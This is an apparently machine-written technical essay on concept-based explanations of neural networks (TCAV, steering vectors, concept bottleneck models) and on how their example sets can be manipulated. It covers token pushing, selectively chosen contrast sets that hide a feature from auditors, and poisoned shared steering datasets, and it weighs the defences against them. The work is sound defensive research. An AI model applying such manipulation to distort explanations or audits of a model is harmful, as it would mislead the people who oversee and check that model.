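# Defending concept-based explanations against manipulated example sets

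## How example sets define a concept inside a network

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network relies on in terms people already use, such as "striped", "red" or "bone spur". Many other methods for image classifiers mark the pixels that mattered in one picture and leave the viewer to guess which property of those pixels mattered. A concept-based method tests whether a concept affects a whole class, such as whether stripes raise the network's score for "zebra". The user defines "stripes" by supplying a small set of striped pictures, so anyone who can alter those pictures can alter the result without modifying the network.

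A defender can test the example pictures before using them, compare the results from different collections of pictures, compute with methods that tolerate some bad examples, train the network so that its concepts withstand disturbance, or control where the pictures come from. All of these defences protect the same short calculation, which turns a set of examples into a direction and then, in most uses, turns the direction into a score.

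### From pictures to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of that calculation, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV works on a trained network without changing it.

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. In ResNet50, a common image classifier, the last convolutional layer produces 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, *FastCAV*, 2025). An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. TCAV relies on the hypothesis that a human concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in this space.

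Finding the direction takes two sets of inputs. The concept set contains examples of the concept. For stripes, these might be pictures of striped cloth, wallpaper and fish. The non-concept set provides contrast and usually consists of random pictures. The concept need not be among the network's labels, and the pictures need not come from its training data. For one of their tests, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The concept vector, also called a concept activation vector (CAV), is the direction from the non-concept activations to the concept activations.

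One of two common ways to compute the concept vector is to train a linear classifier, as Kim and colleagues do. The classifier fits a flat boundary to separate the concept examples from the rest, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept side. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that the original software uses a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression. If the classifier's accuracy shows that it cannot separate the two groups, the layer has probably not encoded the concept in a form that a single direction can capture.

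The other way needs no training at all. Average the activations of each set and subtract:

w = mean(concept) − mean(non-concept)

This is the difference of means. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives it for two labels by finding the vector that best accounts for the activation given the concept label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activation. The FastCAV method of Schmalwasser and colleagues uses the vector from the mean of all examples to the concept mean. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this vector is exactly half the difference of means when the two sets are equally large. With unequal sets, the two vectors still differ only in length.

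The angle between the classifier's normal and the difference of means depends on the shape of the clouds. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the two directions coincide under strong assumptions, chiefly that both clouds are Gaussian and scatter equally in every direction. On seven large image models, they measured an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 to 37 degrees. The directions are therefore close for a space of hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but not identical. Their method was also about 46 times faster on average, which helps when recomputing a vector many times as a check.

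The gap arises because activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, and a classifier's boundary tilts to use that variation if doing so separates the sets better. Pahde and colleagues call such variation a distractor. They built three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept at will, for instance by printing a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions. Comparing the activations of the same picture with and without the concept gave them the true direction. At every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of means lay closer to the true direction than the classifier's normal did, even though the classifier separated the examples better. High accuracy on the example sets is therefore weak evidence that the vector matches the concept's true direction.

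### From a direction to a score

The next step is to find out whether the direction matters for a class. For an input x, say a photograph of a zebra, one computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation: a list stating how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation rises. The sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient with the concept vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

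S(x) = gradient of the class score at x · w

A positive S(x) means a small step from this photograph's activation in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score, and a negative value means the step would lower it.

A layer with only two numbers is enough to see the whole calculation. Suppose the striped pictures have the mean activation (4, 0), the random pictures have the mean (0, 0), and the gradient of the zebra score is (1, −1). Then

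w = (4, 0) − (0, 0) = (4, 0)

S = 1 × 4 + (−1) × 0 = 4

The sensitivity is positive, so stripes count in favour of "zebra". The zebra score falls as the second number rises, but this doesn't affect S because the second entry of w is zero. Kim and colleagues rescale the concept vector to length 1, which would give w = (1, 0) and S = 1. This rescaling can change the size of S but not its sign.

The vector w depends as much on the non-concept set as on the concept set. If the random pictures had the mean (0, −4), the same striped pictures would give w = (4, 4) and S = 0, and stripes would seem not to matter. Schnoor and colleagues describe this dependence as a neglected weakness, since the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary. Kim and colleagues also compute relative vectors, where they choose the non-concept set deliberately. For stripes, they use dotted and meshed textures, so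 that the vector captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

The method used to compute the concept vector can also determine the sign of the concept's measured effect. In this example, the two means are still at (4, 0) and (0, 0), and the activations in both sets have variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and a covariance of −1.5, so points further to the right tend to sit lower. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a vector along (1, 1.5). Its dot product with the gradient is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so stripes now appear to count against "zebra", although the examples and the network are the same.

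In a real network the gradient differs from input to input, so TCAV uses many inputs from a class. The TCAV score is the share of these inputs for which S(x) is greater than zero. Suppose seven of ten zebra photographs have the gradient (1, −1) and the other three have (−1, −1). With w = (4, 0), the sensitivities are 4 for the seven and −4 for the three, and the TCAV score is 0.7. A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly all inputs towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes nearly all of them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with many random non-concept sets and discard concepts whose scores a statistical test cannot distinguish from 0.5.

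The share ignores the size of the effect. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 4, and when many inputs have sensitivities close to zero, a slight turn of the concept vector can flip all their signs. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute much of the remaining variation in TCAV scores between random non-concept sets to such borderline inputs. The magnitude version instead averages S(x) over the inputs, which gives (7 × 4 − 3 × 4) / 10 = 1.6 for the ten zebras. Brown and Kvinge (2021) use this version in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, averaging over the images that the network classifies as the class in question. For stripes and zebras in InceptionV1, another standard image classifier, they obtained values between 0.66 and 0.90 at four successive layers. Such values depend on the length of the concept vector, so they are comparable only if the analyst scales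 all vectors to the same length.

When the examples haven't been manipulated, TCAV scores seem to track what a network uses. Kim and colleagues tested this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that carried a written caption. They trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks still worked. This gave an approximate ground truth for whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores followed it closely. Pixel maps of the same kind of network were much worse at showing people which mattered more. Fifty online workers who looked at the maps identified the more important concept 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

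### Steering vectors and concept bottleneck models

A steering vector is a concept vector added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) computes it from pairs of prompts, which serve as the example set. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations, and during generation the user adds a multiple of it at every position after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility (roughly, consenting to changes by developers) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability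 to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy barely changed the same measure. Pairing is meant to cancel everything except the behaviour, but *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that if the two groups of prompts also differ in length, syntax or answer format, the vector may pick up those differences instead.

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict labelled concepts first and then derive its answer from those predictions alone. Their model for knee X-rays estimates ten clinical features, including bone spurs, and grades the arthritis from these ten values, so a radiologist can correct a wrong value and see how the grade changes. The concept labels on the training data serve as the example set, since the model learns what a bone spur is from the X-rays labelled "bone spur". Such labels are expensive,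 so some newer variants replace them with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that the concepts are then only as reliable as CLIP. The design has also been applied to language models such as Steerling-8B, released by Guide Labs in February 2026, which lets users suppress or amplify individual concepts while it generates text.

### Why the examples matter for security

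Concept sets are small because somebody has to find and label each picture of a concept, whereas random pictures are easy to collect. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, classes in Broden, a public collection of labelled visual concepts used in much of this research, have about 50 examples on average. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, and Brown and Kvinge use 40. In a set of 50, each example contributes a fiftieth of the concept mean. An attacker could change the whole set by editing 50 files, far fewer than the more than a million in the training data of a typical image classifier.

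Researchers also reuse example sets. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn existing networks into bottleneck models by computing a concept vector from 50 pairs of images for each concept and training a simple predictor on top. They use visual concepts from Broden both for general image classification and for recognising objects in everyday scenes, and they use one set of eight dermatological concepts for two collections of skin lesions. Steering researchers do the same. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their question pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also builds its vectors from existing multiple-choice datasets.

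Brown and Kvinge therefore call the concept examples a "single point of failure". An attacker who alters the shared pictures of stripes corrupts the answer to every later question about stripes, for any class and possibly for many networks, whereas altering one input to a classifier corrupts only one prediction. People act on those answers. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a high score for the mild grade to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network did tend to grade mild cases too high, and the doctor they consulted wanted to make it rely less on that sign. If the score had been false, this change would have corrected the wrong thing.

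An attack on TCAV leaves the network's weights and predictions unchanged, so ordinary testing does not detect it. Altered examples do more damage when they are used to build a steering vector or a bottleneck made of concept vectors, because they then help determine what the model does.

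## What counts as a manipulated example set

Someone manipulates an example set when they choose, alter, relabel or leave out examples in order to change the explanation, and then present the set as an ordinary sample of the concept or of its contrast. The requirement of intent excludes accidental flaws, such as blurred photographs, and the requirement of pretence excludes the relative vectors of Kim and colleagues, who chose their contrast deliberately but told their readers so.

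Some manipulations require more of the attacker than others. A taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In attacks on example sets, capability means what the attacker can change, how many examples they can change, and whether a person looking through the set could notice.

### What the attacker changes and knows

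An attacker can edit the concept pictures, change labels so that spotted cloth is included among the examples of stripes, or tamper with the non-concept set. Wrong labels are a particular danger for concept bottleneck models. The network and the photographs of the class under study are separate targets from the example set. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to altered images that a network misclassified as zebras, and got a different pattern of scores than for real zebras. They did not alter the pictures of stripes, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulated example sets.

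The contamination fraction is the share of a set's examples that someone has altered, mislabelled or inserted. It should be measured over the examples used in the calculation, because a share of a larger collection can mislead. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, attacked methods that give each neuron of a network a label such as "bus". They changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of the 63,296 pictures in the Broden dataset, or 4 percent. But most concepts appear in fewer than 5 percent of those pictures, and the attack alters the parts of pictures that show the old or the new concept. It may therefore have altered nearly all the pictures that mattered for that label.

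Some kinds of manipulation are easier to see than others. Anyone who opens the file can spot a wrong label. For edited pictures, researchers usually limit how far any pixel value may move, such as 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent. They use this limit instead of testing whether people notice the edit. An unedited picture that somebody selected for its effect shows no sign of manipulation.

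Attackers also differ in what they know. Some may know only that people will use a certain collection to study image classifiers. Others know the network, the layer, how the analyst computes the concept vector, or the non-concept set. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and chooses the manipulation to get around it. For example, a defender who discards every example more than a certain distance from the others will remove the altered examples of an attacker who didn't anticipate this, but an adaptive attacker will keep each one just within that distance. Success against an attack designed with no defence in mind is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

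### Honest faults with the same effect

Example sets can also be flawed without an attacker. Pictures can be noisy, labels can be wrong, and most of the pictures can show something else alongside the concept. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish random corruption of steering data from swapped labels and from examples that all represent some other behaviour, and they note that some of this may be accidental.

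Noise too faint to see can change an explanation. When Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to every picture, with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the pixel range, one labelling method changed its descriptions of up to 28 percent of the neurons in a deep layer.

A background that accompanies the concept can do more harm to a concept vector, because it shifts all the activations the same way and so doesn't average out. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) lists examples from popular datasets, such as coloured plasters in a collection of skin-lesion photographs and shirt collars in a collection of faces. If plasters are common in the pictures an analyst collects for some type of lesion, the resulting vector points partly towards plasters.

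Two carefully labelled collections can produce very different vectors for the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to compute vectors for 32 concepts, once from the ADE20k collection and once from Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.078, which corresponds to an angle of more than 85 degrees. Yet on average, the vectors separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it well. The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of Pascal but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k. A wide angle between two "striped" vectors therefore gives a defender reason to investigate, but doesn't establish that anyone manipulated the examples.

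### A hard case: the flattering contrast

Suppose a company wants to show that its skin-lesion classifier ignores plasters. Its analyst uses photographs of lesions with plasters as the concept set and photographs of lesions beside rulers and ink marks as the contrast set. If the network reacts to any foreign object on the skin, that reaction is present in the mean activations of both sets. Subtracting one mean from the other removes it, so the score for plasters falls even though every picture is genuine, every label is correct, and the contamination fraction is zero.

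In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) carried out a very similar attack on SHAP, another kind of explanation. SHAP divides a difference in a model's output among the input features, such as age or gender. Like a concept vector, it needs a background sample for contrast. In their scenario, an auditor has found that a company's model favours one group and wants to know whether the model uses the sensitive attribute directly. The company supplies a background sample of real records selected to make the attribute look unimportant. On real datasets, this reduced the attribute's measured contribution by up to 90 percent. Repeating the calculation on the supplied records does not protect the auditor, because it gives the same result the company reported.

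This company is also an adaptive attacker. The auditor has the model's outputs for all the records and can test whether the sample looks like a random draw, so the company runs the same tests first and picks a sample that rarely fails them.

Under the definition above, whether the plaster analyst manipulated the example set depends on the analyst's conduct, because the files could be identical in all three of these cases. If the analyst writes "plasters compared with rulers and ink marks", they have computed a relative vector, and readers can judge whether it answers their question. If they try several contrasts, keep the one with the lowest score and call it "other lesion photographs", they have manipulated the set. If they had only the ruler photographs available and didn't think about the consequences, they have made an honest mistake.

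A defender sees only the files, so this definition is harder to apply than one that required altered files. But the narrower definition would exclude what may be the easiest manipulation, which is selecting unaltered files to mislead. Research-integrity rules have the same difficulty. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) counts "changing or omitting data or results" as falsification when the research record then misrepresents the research, and it exempts honest error. Its guidance, ORI (2025), requires institutions to consider any evidence of honest error but not to disprove a possibility for which there is no evidence. By the same reasoning, statistical tests can find a suspicious example set, but a finding of manipulation also needs a record of how someone chose the examples.

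How much an analyst can gain depends on how freely they can choose the examples. Redrawing random pictures until a good result turns up is inefficient, and Laberge and colleagues point out that in their setting it would take an enormous number of attempts. For concept vectors, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance between draws is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so four times as many examples halve the typical deviation. Choosing a different kind of picture, as the plaster analyst does, avoids this limit because it shifts the mean.

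### Token pushing

Brown and Kvinge provide the clearest evidence that small edits to pictures can change the direction of a concept vector. They published their token pushing attack in 2021 and a revised study at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. "Token" is their word for a concept example. The attacker slightly changes every concept picture so that its activation moves towards the average activation of unrelated pictures. In a set of striped pictures, the stripes remain plainly visible, but the network's activations become more like those for unrelated pictures.

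Moving the striped mean towards the random mean turns the vector only if the striped mean also moves sideways. In the earlier two-number layer, the striped mean is at (4, 0), the random mean is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (1, −1). If the attack moved the striped mean straight to (1, 0), the vector would become shorter but keep its direction, and rescaling it to length 1 would undo the damage. But changes to pixels can't control activations that precisely. If they also push the mean sideways by 2, it ends up at (1, 2) and the sensitivity is 1 − 2 = −1. Without the inward pull, the same sideways push would put the mean at (4, 2), and the sensitivity would be 4 − 2 = 2, still positive. Pulling the set inwards makes any sideways movement turn the vector further, which is presumably much of the reason the attack works.

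In their main experiment, Brown and Kvinge used InceptionV1, 40 pictures of stripes, and 70 separate non-concept sets of 50 random pictures each, with a limit of 8 steps per pixel value. They measured magnitude scores for stripes and zebras at four successive layers.

| Concept set | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pictures with plain random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
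| Token pushing aimed at the layer tested | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The attack cut the scores by 38 to 58 percent. They stayed above zero, so stripes still counted in favour of "zebra" on average. The scores were averaged over 70 non-concept sets, so a poor choice of set is unlikely to explain the drop.

At mixed3b, noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half of the drop that token pushing caused there. At the other layers, noise made little difference. A likely explanation is that the network responds to graininess itself at mixed3b. Only the concept pictures were grainy, so the vector would have pointed partly from smooth pictures toward grainy ones.

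The size of the permitted change also matters. *Brittle Interpretations* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021), the first version of the study, limited each pixel value to a change of 4 steps. Attacks aimed at the layer tested lowered the zebra score by 0.40 at mixed3b and 0.29 at mixed4b, but by only 0.07 at mixed3a, and the score rose slightly at mixed4a. That version used smaller example sets and only 20 non-concept sets, so the tighter limit may not fully explain these results. In the later study, the attack's effect also varied by layer. It barely changed the importance of scales for green snakes at mixed3b but greatly reduced it at mixed4a.

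An attacker doesn't need to target the layer where TCAV is run. When Brown and Kvinge aimed the attack at one layer of InceptionV1 and ran TCAV at another, the zebra scores fell to between 0.17 and 0.44. Some of these mismatched attacks lowered the scores more than the matched ones.

In the targeted version, the attacker alters the concept pictures so that their activations approach those of a chosen concept. Brown and Kvinge did this to pictures of corgis, with honeycombed textures as the target, and then measured how important corgis were for the class "honeycomb". The score rose above its original value at all six layers they examined. Pictures of dumbbells and bubbly textures gave the same result. Someone could use this attack to discredit a sound network, because a classifier that seems to rely on corgis to recognise honeycombs looks broken.

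Pictures altered for one network can mislead an analyst who studies another. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of stripes using InceptionV1, then used them to run TCAV on MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, and on a Vision Transformer, which has a quite different design. The zebra scores fell significantly at every layer they tested except block 4 of the transformer. The first version of their paper found weaker transfer to ResNet-18: a large drop in the first of four blocks, a smaller one in the third, and no real effect in the other two.

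The same altered pictures also disrupt faceted feature visualization, which generates an image to show what activates a neuron and uses a concept vector to steer that image towards a concept. Brown and Kvinge measured the change with a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two collections of images using features from an image network. Two runs with different unaltered sets were 0.26 apart. Images made with the attacked set were 1.39 and 1.34 from those two runs, but adding plain noise to the concept pictures produced distances of 1.21 and 1.14, and the noisy and attacked results were only 0.36 apart. By this measure, the method is fragile to almost any disturbance of the concept set, and the attack adds little beyond the effect of noise. Images generated from the attacked vectors alone still resembled the concept, so looking at such images isn't a dependable check.

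### An attack without pictures

Brown and Kvinge did not change the non-concept set. Schnoor and colleagues start from the concept vector's dependence on that set, whose make-up they call "rather arbitrary". In their attack, the attacker chooses whether the sensitivities for each class should be positive or negative, then searches activation space (the lists of numbers inside the network) for a concept vector that gives as many inputs as possible the chosen sign. They demonstrate the attack on a ResNet-18 network with three classes of small pictures from CIFAR-10. Different choices of signs shift the distributions of the sensitivities and therefore the TCAV scores.

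This shows that suitable directions exist, which isn't very surprising in a layer with thousands of dimensions and only three classes to satisfy, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach those directions with pictures. An attacker who can write activations directly already controls the computer that produces the explanation and could change the score directly. A realistic attacker would have to find or make pictures that produce the required activations and still pass as ordinary non-concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues present their attack as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to future work.

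### How realistic the attacker is

Token pushing requires fairly little of the attacker. Under the threat model in *Brittle Interpretations*, the attacker must be able to change the concept pictures, before or after someone collects them, and must have access to a network trained on the same data as the one under study. The attacker doesn't need the photographs of the class or the name of the explanation method. The first version assumed that the attacker knows the layer, but the results for mismatched layers suggest that this knowledge helps less than one might expect.

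The difficult part is getting write access to the example set, but there are plausible ways to get it. Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor who can't collect pictures for every task and so relies on the developer's, even though the developer has the strongest motive to manipulate them. An attacker could also tamper with publicly shared data. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, treat shared steering datasets as a supply-chain risk and point out that people already publish and download ready-made steering vectors.

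Nobody is known to have manipulated an example set for a concept-based explanation outside a research experiment. This is weak reassurance, since the altered pictures look normal and few analysts would have had a reason to check them. With no real cases to study, estimates of the danger rest on experiments in which nobody defended the example set. The attacker in Brown and Kvinge's study had no defence to adapt to, so their numbers indicate how far an unprotected explanation can go wrong. Only a test with an attacker who adapts to a particular defence can show how much damage is still possible against it.

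### A few examples changed a lot, or all examples changed a little

Defences differ most in how they cope with the number of altered examples. When the analyst uses the difference of means, the arithmetic is simple:

shift of the concept mean = contamination fraction × average shift of the altered examples

In the two-number layer, the concept mean (4, 0) gives a sensitivity of 4. To bring this down to zero, an attacker can move the mean to (4, 4), a shift of 4 along the second axis. In a set of 50 pictures, the attacker could do so by moving

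- 5 pictures by 40 each,
- 20 pictures by 10 each, or
- all 50 pictures by 4 each.

The resulting vector is the same each time, but the sets look very different to a defender. In the earlier example, activations had a standard deviation of 1 along this axis. Five pictures at a distance of 40 are far outside the rest, and removing them restores the original vector. If all 50 pictures have moved by 4, the distances between them are unchanged, so no picture stands out. There is also no unaltered majority to rely on, and the defender can discover the shift only by comparing the set with something outside it. An attacker who knows that the defender removes outliers will therefore move more pictures by smaller amounts.

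A linear classifier doesn't follow this formula exactly, because examples near its boundary can influence it more than the rest. A few outliers still affect it differently from a shift in the whole cloud of examples.

"A lot" and "a little" refer here to activations. Small changes to pixels can move an activation a long way, so a picture whose activation is an extreme outlier may look normal to a reviewer. A reviewer may also easily spot a mislabelled picture even if its activation lies close to the others.

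Token pushing alters every example in the set, so its contamination fraction is 1. A background that appears with the concept in every picture also affects the whole set. So does the plaster analyst's flattering choice of contrast pictures, which shifts the non-concept mean even though no single picture is out of place. But a few wrong labels or inserted pictures leave most of the set sound.

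## Validity: testing one example set before it is used

An analyst who receives 50 pictures of stripes often has no second collection to compare them with, so the first defence is to test whether the set itself is valid. An example set is valid if it represents the named concept to the network under study, so that the difference between the concept and non-concept activations comes almost entirely from that concept. Analysts usually measure other properties. A set is separable if a linear classifier can tell its activations from those of the non-concept examples, and a score is significant if it differs from what chance would produce.

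*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as using the classifier's accuracy to judge whether the network has encoded the concept, and the sensitivity scores to judge whether the network uses it. Both answers depend on the vector representing the concept it is named after. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines this assumption. A vector computed from striped pictures may encode red as well as stripes. The paper calls such a vector entangled with red if it also gives higher values to red pictures than to pictures without red. A vector can also encode position. When the stripes in a set of artificial pictures were always on one side, the resulting vectors represented stripes on that side. Nobody had tampered with these example sets, yet they failed to represent stripes regardless of position.

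### Accuracy on held-out examples

The classifier's accuracy is informative only on examples it did not train on. In a layer with 512 numbers, a flat boundary can divide almost any 100 points into any two groups. A classifier will therefore perfectly separate the 50 striped pictures it trained on from 50 random ones, as it would two sets of random pictures. Low accuracy on held-out examples can mean that the layer doesn't encode the concept along a direction, or that the set contains so many unrelated pictures that they share no usable property. According to Nicolson and colleagues, classifiers for concept vectors typically reach 80 to 95 percent.

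Accuracy estimates are imprecise when the example sets are small. If an analyst holds out ten pictures from each set and the classifier gets 18 of the 20 right, the accuracy is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. The effect of moderate contamination can easily fit within that range. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to up to 20 percent of the training pictures, which showed handwritten digits and clothing. Two kinds of linear classifier lost at most about seven percentage points of accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer could measure this loss because they had 2,000 clean test pictures, but on 20 held-out pictures it would amount to between one and two pictures.

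Deliberate contamination can be even harder to detect. In a second experiment, Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on some training pictures and relabelled them all as one chosen class. The linear classifiers lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but they assigned at least 96 percent of the test pictures with the square to the chosen class.

Held-out examples also tend to come from the same source as the rest. If an attacker has altered all 50 pictures, the ten held out share the alteration with the other forty, so the classifier still recognizes them. Accuracy may even rise, because all the concept pictures share the alteration and the random pictures lack it. The test provides independent evidence only if the held-out pictures come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

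Testing a vector on trusted pictures can still miss the manipulation. In the two-number layer used earlier, token pushing turned the vector for stripes from (4, 0) to (1, 2), and the sensitivity for zebras fell from 4 to −1. If unaltered activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, unaltered striped pictures still lie, on average, 1.8 standard deviations further along the turned vector than random pictures do. With the best threshold, the turned vector would classify 81 percent of trusted pictures correctly, compared with 98 percent for the original vector. An analyst who regards anything above 80 percent as normal would therefore accept a vector that gives the effect the wrong sign.

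### Why separable does not mean valid

An analyst who relies on accuracy is making an argument of this form:

1. Valid sets are separable.
2. This set is separable.
3. So this set is valid.

The first step is reasonable if the network encodes the concept along a direction, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because sets that represent something else are separable too. Schnoor and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy when each group's positions along the vector follow a normal distribution. Under that formula, the accuracy depends only on each group's mean and variance and the groups' relative sizes, not on what the pictures show.

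The corgi attack by Brown and Kvinge, which made corgis seem important for honeycombs, is a counterexample to the idea that an example set is valid if it passes tests of separability and significance. Honeycombed textures are distinctive, so a classifier should easily separate corgis with honeycomb-like activations from random photographs. A more effective attack should make the set pass both tests more easily.

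The argument also does not rule out the flattering contrast for the skin-lesion classifier. Every photograph is correctly labelled, and photographs with plasters are easy to separate from photographs with rulers and ink marks, even on held-out examples, but this high accuracy confirms only that plasters differ from rulers and ink marks.

Low accuracy is more informative. If a set isn't separable on trusted examples, either the set isn't valid or the layer doesn't encode the concept along a direction. In both cases, the analyst shouldn't use the vector.

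### The t-test against random sets

To exclude meaningless concept vectors, Kim and colleagues compute the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. A two-sided t-test then asks whether the resulting TCAV scores differ on average from the neutral score of 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

They also halve the usual significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 4.5, which is highly significant although the effect is tiny.

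The t-test guards against a result that depends on which random pictures the analyst drew. It doesn't detect a fault in the concept pictures if every run uses the same ones. More runs make the average more precise but don't remove the fault.

For the same reason, the test can fail to exclude meaningless sets, which was its original purpose. Suppose an analyst uses 50 random pictures as the "concept". By chance, their mean activation differs slightly from the mean of random pictures in general, and this difference is the same in all 500 runs. If the non-concept sets also have 50 pictures each, their means vary around the general mean by a similar amount. In the simplest case, where the means vary normally and all photographs of the class have the same gradient, the average score of a meaningless set is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test treats any average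 outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 as significant, so about nine in ten meaningless sets would pass. An analyst can avoid this by repeating the whole procedure with many different random sets in place of the concept set and checking whether the average for stripes stands out from theirs.

Brown and Kvinge's results show that a false score can vary little across repeated measurements. Over 70 non-concept sets, their scores for unaltered stripes were 0.66 to 0.90, with margins of error between 0.01 and 0.04. When they aimed token pushing at the layer under test, the margins widened to between 0.05 and 0.10, which might have made a careful analyst suspicious. But when they aimed it at the network's final outputs, the scores fell to between 0.33 and 0.37 with margins of only 0.02 to 0.03, so repeating the measurement would have made an analyst more confident in the wrong scores.

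A valid example set doesn't have to produce a significant score either. A valid set of stripes should produce no significant score for a class that has nothing to do with stripes. An attacker can therefore also exploit the test by making a relevant concept look insignificant. In Brown and Kvinge's experiment with MobileNetV2, the network was sensitive to stripes at all three layers they examined before the attack and at none of them afterwards. An analyst who followed the usual rule and dropped insignificant concepts would have reported that stripes don't matter for zebras.

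Better statistics can make significance more reliable without changing what it measures. Because of borderline inputs, Wenkmann and Garreau found, the variance of TCAV scores often falls at first as the analyst adds random pictures and then levels off. The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues replaces each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(sensitivity / its standard deviation)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the standard deviation measures how much the sensitivity would vary if the analyst drew new examples. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.001 gives a vote of about 0.5, and a sensitivity of 4 gives a vote of almost exactly 1. Under the method's assumptions, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. "True" means the value that unlimited examples from the same source would give, so if someone has tampered with the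 source, the method estimates the tampered value more accurately.

### Ranking pictures by the concept vector

Ranking tests the meaning of the vector more directly. Kim and colleagues took pictures that they hadn't used to compute the vector and sorted them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits and ties. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing them. They suggest using such rankings to reveal biases in the example pictures.

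A defender learns most from ranking a mixed collection of trusted pictures that includes many concepts besides the named one. If a corgi vector ranks honeycombs above corgis, something is wrong, regardless of the accuracy and the t-test result. Of the whole-set tests, this one seems the most likely to expose a targeted attack, although Kim and colleagues demonstrated it only on unaltered sets. It requires the defender to include pictures of the attacker's target, and the attacker can choose a target that the defender wouldn't think of.

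A partial turn of the vector is harder to notice. With the turned vector (1, 2) from the two-number layer, a randomly chosen striped picture would still rank above a randomly chosen unstriped one about 90 percent of the time. The top of the list would look convincing even though the sign of the score had changed. The score depends on how the class output changes along the vector, which ranking pictures by their position along it does not measure.

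### Visualising the vector with DeepDream

DeepDream produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. It starts from an image, often random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. Kim and colleagues applied it to concept vectors for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies, and obtained patterns that resembled these concepts. They proposed the method as a way to confirm visually that a vector represents its concept. DeepDream should therefore reveal a vector that has little to do with its name, such as one computed from a mislabelled folder.

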